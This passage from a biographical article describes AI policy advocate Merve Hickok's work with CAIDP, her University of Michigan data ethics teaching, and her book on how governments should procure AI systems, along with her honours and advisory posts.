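In August 2023, soon after Hickok became president, CAIDP filed a second FTC complaint, this time about Zoom's use of AI. Since then, it has mostly sent written advice to governments and international bodies. In the first half of 2025, it commented on AI policy in India and Lesotho, the White House's plan for AI, and California's draft rules on automated decisions. It also urged the association of American state attorneys general to oppose federal attempts to override state AI laws.

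CAIDP issues these statements in its own name, so they don't show what Hickok herself wrote. Several cover subjects she has worked on for years. In April 2024, for example, CAIDP sent the Office of Management and Budget comments on how agencies should buy AI systems, and that September it advised the Senate on preparing workers for AI.

Her role was probably larger in the international campaigns, because the policy group she directs is responsible for them. CAIDP has pressed governments to sign and ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and is the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. CAIDP has also asked the UN Human Rights Council to appoint a special rapporteur, an independent expert who would investigate how AI affects human rights.

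By its own count, CAIDP has grown in these years. In March 2023 it claimed a network of experts and advocates in 60 countries. By June 2025 it was educating people in more than 100, according to Hickok's conference biography. These figures show how widely CAIDP recruits but don't measure how often governments take its advice.

The 2026 edition of the index fills three volumes, according to CAIDP's home page. On 21 July 2026, CAIDP joined the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and a group of AI experts in filing a court brief in support of AB 2013, a California law that requires generative AI developers to publish information about their training data. In their open letter three years earlier, Hickok and Rotenberg had criticised OpenAI for withholding such information. Hickok may have had little part in writing the brief, since it concerns American law, the legal group's field.

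## Teaching, book, honours and present posts

### University of Michigan

Hickok is president of CAIDP and has three roles at the University of Michigan. She is a lecturer at its School of Information, an adviser on responsible data and AI at its data science institute, and affiliated faculty in the Ford School of Public Policy's programme on science and technology. In June 2026, her university biography listed her as a Lecturer II, a teaching rank outside the tenure track.

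It is less clear when she started. The syllabus for the University of Michigan School of Information's *SIADS 503* (2023) credits Hickok and a colleague, Melissa Chalmers, with recording videos and revising the content "since the course was launched in 2020". That could mean she was there from the launch, or only that the two had shared the work over those years. She was probably at the school by 2022, when it publicised her comments on bossware.

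The four-week course, Data Science Ethics, is part of an online master's degree in applied data science and runs on the teaching platform Coursera. In March 2023 Chalmers was the instructor and Hickok was one of three lecturers under her. A year later Hickok was the instructor, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *SIADS 503* (2024).

| Week | Topic | Written assignment | Share of grade |
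|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misconceptions about data ethics; privacy | Memo about a privacy concern | 15% |
| 2 | Bias and classification | Evaluation of the What-If Tool, Google software for testing how a model responds to different inputs | 25% |
| 3 | Where data comes from, how people combine it and whether to trust it | Algorithmic impact assessment | 25% |
| 4 | Accountability and governance | Ethics oath, pledge or checklist | 25% |

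Quizzes make up the other 10%. The readings include reports on mortgage algorithms and on a man in Detroit whom police arrested after a facial recognition error. In the last week, students study the limits of audits and transparency, two remedies that Hickok has repeatedly asked governments to require.

Her Michigan Online profile lists four "learning experiences" by her on the university's public platform. The computer scientist H. V. Jagadish teaches a separate, self-paced data science ethics course, which Michigan Online sells for $149.

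### The procurement book

De Gruyter published Hickok's book on how governments buy AI, *From Trustworthy AI Principles to Public Procurement Practices*, in October 2024. She interviewed more than 20 procurement professionals in several countries for the book. Its 15 chapters cover the stages of a purchase, data quality, fairness, security and oversight, and an appendix lists questions for buyers to ask. The chapter on generative AI is only three pages long, so the book is probably mostly about systems that score, classify or predict.

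In a university news story, *UMSI lecturer Merve Hickok publishes new book on dangers of AI* (Hindi, 2024), Hickok said governments had made many commitments to trustworthy AI but "we still procure these systems like we do traditional software". She had already made much of this argument in *Public procurement of artificial intelligence systems* (2022), a paper in the journal *AI & Society*. She and Evanna Hu, who runs a company that tracks authoritarian propaganda, turned it into proposals for the American government in *Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights* (Hickok and Hu, 2024).

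### Why purchasing is a point of control

Government agencies almost always buy AI rather than build it, so they can set contract conditions that change a product before anyone uses it, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Hickok and Hu cite a count of more than 1,200 current or planned uses of AI in American civilian agencies alone.

They also expect federal conditions to spread to states and cities. These governments often buy AI with federal grants that require them to follow federal purchasing rules, and they consult federal guidelines when spending their own money. Most of their vendors also have federal contracts. Public procurement is worth about 13% of GDP, according to OECD's *AI in public procurement*, although most of that money is not spent on AI.

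The argument is also moral. People cannot choose between police forces or benefits offices the way a government can choose between vendors, so those who rely most on public services are the most exposed to a bad system. They also usually have the least power to object.

Hickok and Hu's main example is Randal Reid, a 28-year-old Black man. Police in Georgia arrested him in November 2022 over the theft of designer purses in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. A Louisiana sheriff's office had run surveillance footage through facial recognition software, which wrongly identified him. He spent a week in jail and needed legal help even to find out that software was involved. As far as Hickok and Hu know, the office had bought the product from Clearview AI without assessing its accuracy or possible harms.

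Their statistics fit the case less well because they come from a 2018 study of software that guesses a person's gender. The study found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. In her 2022 paper, Hickok had used more relevant evidence from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that false matches could be 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

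### What goes wrong

American agencies mostly judge AI bids on price and the vendor's past performance. Vendors do not have to show that a product works in real conditions, and they can refuse to answer questions by claiming trade secrecy. Hickok points out that the rules allow this, because federal purchasing regulations exclude source code and algorithms from the descriptive data that comes with a product, and freedom of information law exempts trade secrets. An agency may therefore be unable to explain a decision to the person it affects.

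An agency may also hand over policy choices without noticing. Developers have to turn a legal idea such as fairness into a formula, and Hickok cites research showing that the formulas can conflict. Suppose fraud is more common in one group than another. An imperfect fraud detector cannot wrongly flag the same share of innocent people in both groups, miss the same share of fraudsters in both, and be right equally often about the people it flags. Somebody has to choose between these goals, and if the agency leaves that choice to the vendor, there is no public debate about it.

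Hickok's point that software multiplies harm applies to governments too. MiDAS, software that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect unemployment fraud, wrongly accused more than 40,000 people. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt. According to Hickok, the state's auditor general later found that 93% of the accusations were false.

A bad purchase can also be hard to reverse. Europol, the European Union's police agency, hired Capgemini in 2012 to build an analysis system, and Capgemini subcontracted the work to the data company Palantir. Europol had problems with the software and considered going to court, but could not fully disentangle itself. In Britain, Palantir began work on the health service's Covid-19 data store in March 2020 under a £1 contract, and the extension cost £23.5 million.

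Some of Hickok's examples show the limits of procurement rules. Palantir gave New Orleans a predictive policing system for free, under an arrangement with the mayor that never went through the city's purchasing process. Stricter tests for bidders would not have stopped it, because there was no bidding. A city would need rules that apply whenever it starts using a system, even if the system is free.

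Hickok wants the same checks and documentation for systems that agencies build themselves, because she does not think they can avoid the problem by writing their own software. She cites a lawsuit accusing Immigration and Customs Enforcement of altering a risk-assessment algorithm so that it could no longer recommend releasing anyone.

### Her recommendations

Hickok and Hu propose four steps:

1. The agency shows that AI is the right solution, with evidence that the system beats other methods and works where staff will use it.
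2. It examines the assumptions and design choices behind the system and how they could affect communities.
3. It reduces any harm it foresees. If it cannot, it does not buy the system.
4. It makes sure the system is transparent enough for people to challenge its decisions, including in court.

In Reid's case, the sheriff's office would first have had to show that the software could identify suspects reliably from surveillance footage. It would then have checked the error rates for different groups, in a parish where 36% of residents are not white. It might have banned arrests based on a match alone. Reid would have learned at once that software had picked him out.

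The agency should do all this before it awards the contract. Hickok and Hu also want to ban systems with no valid scientific basis, and they count emotion recognition and predictive policing among these. They would require vendors to support their claims with peer-reviewed research and to publish something like a nutrition label that describes the training data, choice of model and test results. Vendors could keep their source code private. Agencies would reassess each system during its life, perhaps at each contract renewal.

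For the human rights assessment, they recommend a Dutch government template that covers a system's purpose, data, algorithm and effect on fundamental rights. The Netherlands had good reason to want one, because its tax authorities had relied on a self-learning algorithm when they wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families over childcare benefits. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Hickok's 2022 paper confuses that algorithm with SyRI, a separate system for detecting welfare fraud that a Dutch court ruled against in 2020. The essay with Hu does not repeat the mistake.

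The Dutch parliament voted in April 2022 to make such assessments mandatory for algorithms that evaluate people or make decisions about them. A month later the national audit office reported that six of the nine government algorithms it had examined failed basic requirements.

### Objections

Strict requirements could make public contracts slower and drive companies away. Hickok and Hu reply that no successful business would abandon such a large market. This is plausible for big contractors but less so for small firms, which have fewer staff to handle the paperwork. They answer the objection that tougher rules would help China sell AI abroad by saying that nobody would design a passenger plane without seatbelts because leaving them out was simpler and more efficient. The comparison holds only if their safeguards are as necessary as seatbelts, which a critic would dispute.

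Another objection comes from the University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, which describes this as a task "that should not be left to procurement" and notes that Britain has no regulator directly responsible for monitoring the public sector's adoption of AI. Hickok and Hu also call for legislation, and see purchasing rules as useful both before and after it passes.

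A harder problem is that buyers may not be capable of doing the checks. An article from the Open Contracting Partnership, which campaigns for more open public contracting, compares AI to a hazardous product and warns that public buyers lack their usual tools for reducing risk. This supports Hickok's diagnosis, but it also means she is relying on officials who are poorly equipped for the work. She made a similar point in 2022, arguing that agencies often turn to AI because they are short of staff and skills, and that the same shortage leaves them unable to question the vendor. She thinks an agency should have capable staff before it decides to buy. Many agencies would then have to buy less AI, at least for a while, and judging by her argument, she would probably accept that.

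De Gruyter's page for the book calls it the first in-depth analysis of its subject and quotes two endorsements. Gabriela Ramos, a senior UNESCO official, praised its "concrete advice". Marc Rotenberg called it "the foundational work in the AI field", a broad claim for a book on procurement. Neither was a disinterested reviewer, since Rotenberg founded CAIDP, which advises UNESCO.

The OECD, one of the bodies Hickok wants to influence, cites her 2022 paper in a passage about how AI can make procurement work more efficient. She may not have intended that use, since the paper is about the danger of buying AI.

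### Honours

Women in AI Ethics included Hickok in its list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics for 2021. She has served the network as a regional lead, so this recognition came partly from colleagues. Women in AI, a separate organisation, named her runner-up for Responsible AI Leader of the Year in 2022 and gave her a lifetime achievement award in 2023. Her biographies do not explain how either organisation chose its winners.

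Michigan Online gives the name of Hickok's 2023 award as "Responsible AI Leader of the Year", while CAIDP's spring 2026 biography gives it as "Women in AI of the Year". The CAIDP biography, which has the later date, still describes the 2023 award as her latest, so she had probably won no others by then. Her School of Information page lists no honours after 2022.

### International posts and the Japan fellowship

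According to CAIDP's biography, Hickok holds expert positions with the OECD, the Council of Europe, and UNESCO, the last through its Experts without Borders network. The OECD post is the best documented. In January 2026, her OECD.AI profile listed her as a civil society member of the Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability. The profile still gave her old title of research director at CAIDP, so the OECD may not have checked the rest recently either. Her Tech Policy Press profile also lists the United Nations and European Union committees among the bodies she advises, but does not name the committees.

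These posts overlap with her work for CAIDP's policy group, so she advises the three organisations as an expert while CAIDP lobbies them. This is not improper, since the OECD openly lists her as a representative of civil society.

CAIDP also describes her as a Council on Foreign Relations–Hitachi Fellow researching American and Japanese AI policy and governance. The title matches the Hitachi-sponsored programme described in the Council's *International Affairs Fellowship in Japan*. The programme sends mid-career Americans to a Japanese host institution for three to twelve months and pays them $7,700 a month. A committee interviews the most promising applicants and judges them on their professional record, project and ability to work across cultures. The programme makes three to five awards a year.

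The fellowship has probably ended. An earlier CAIDP biography mentioned it in July 2025, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Welcomes 2026–27 Class of Visiting Fellows* lists Francisco Bencosme and Bradford Mills as the two fellows for Japan, so Hickok must have belonged to an earlier class. CAIDP's biographies do not give the year, her host institution or any publication from the research.
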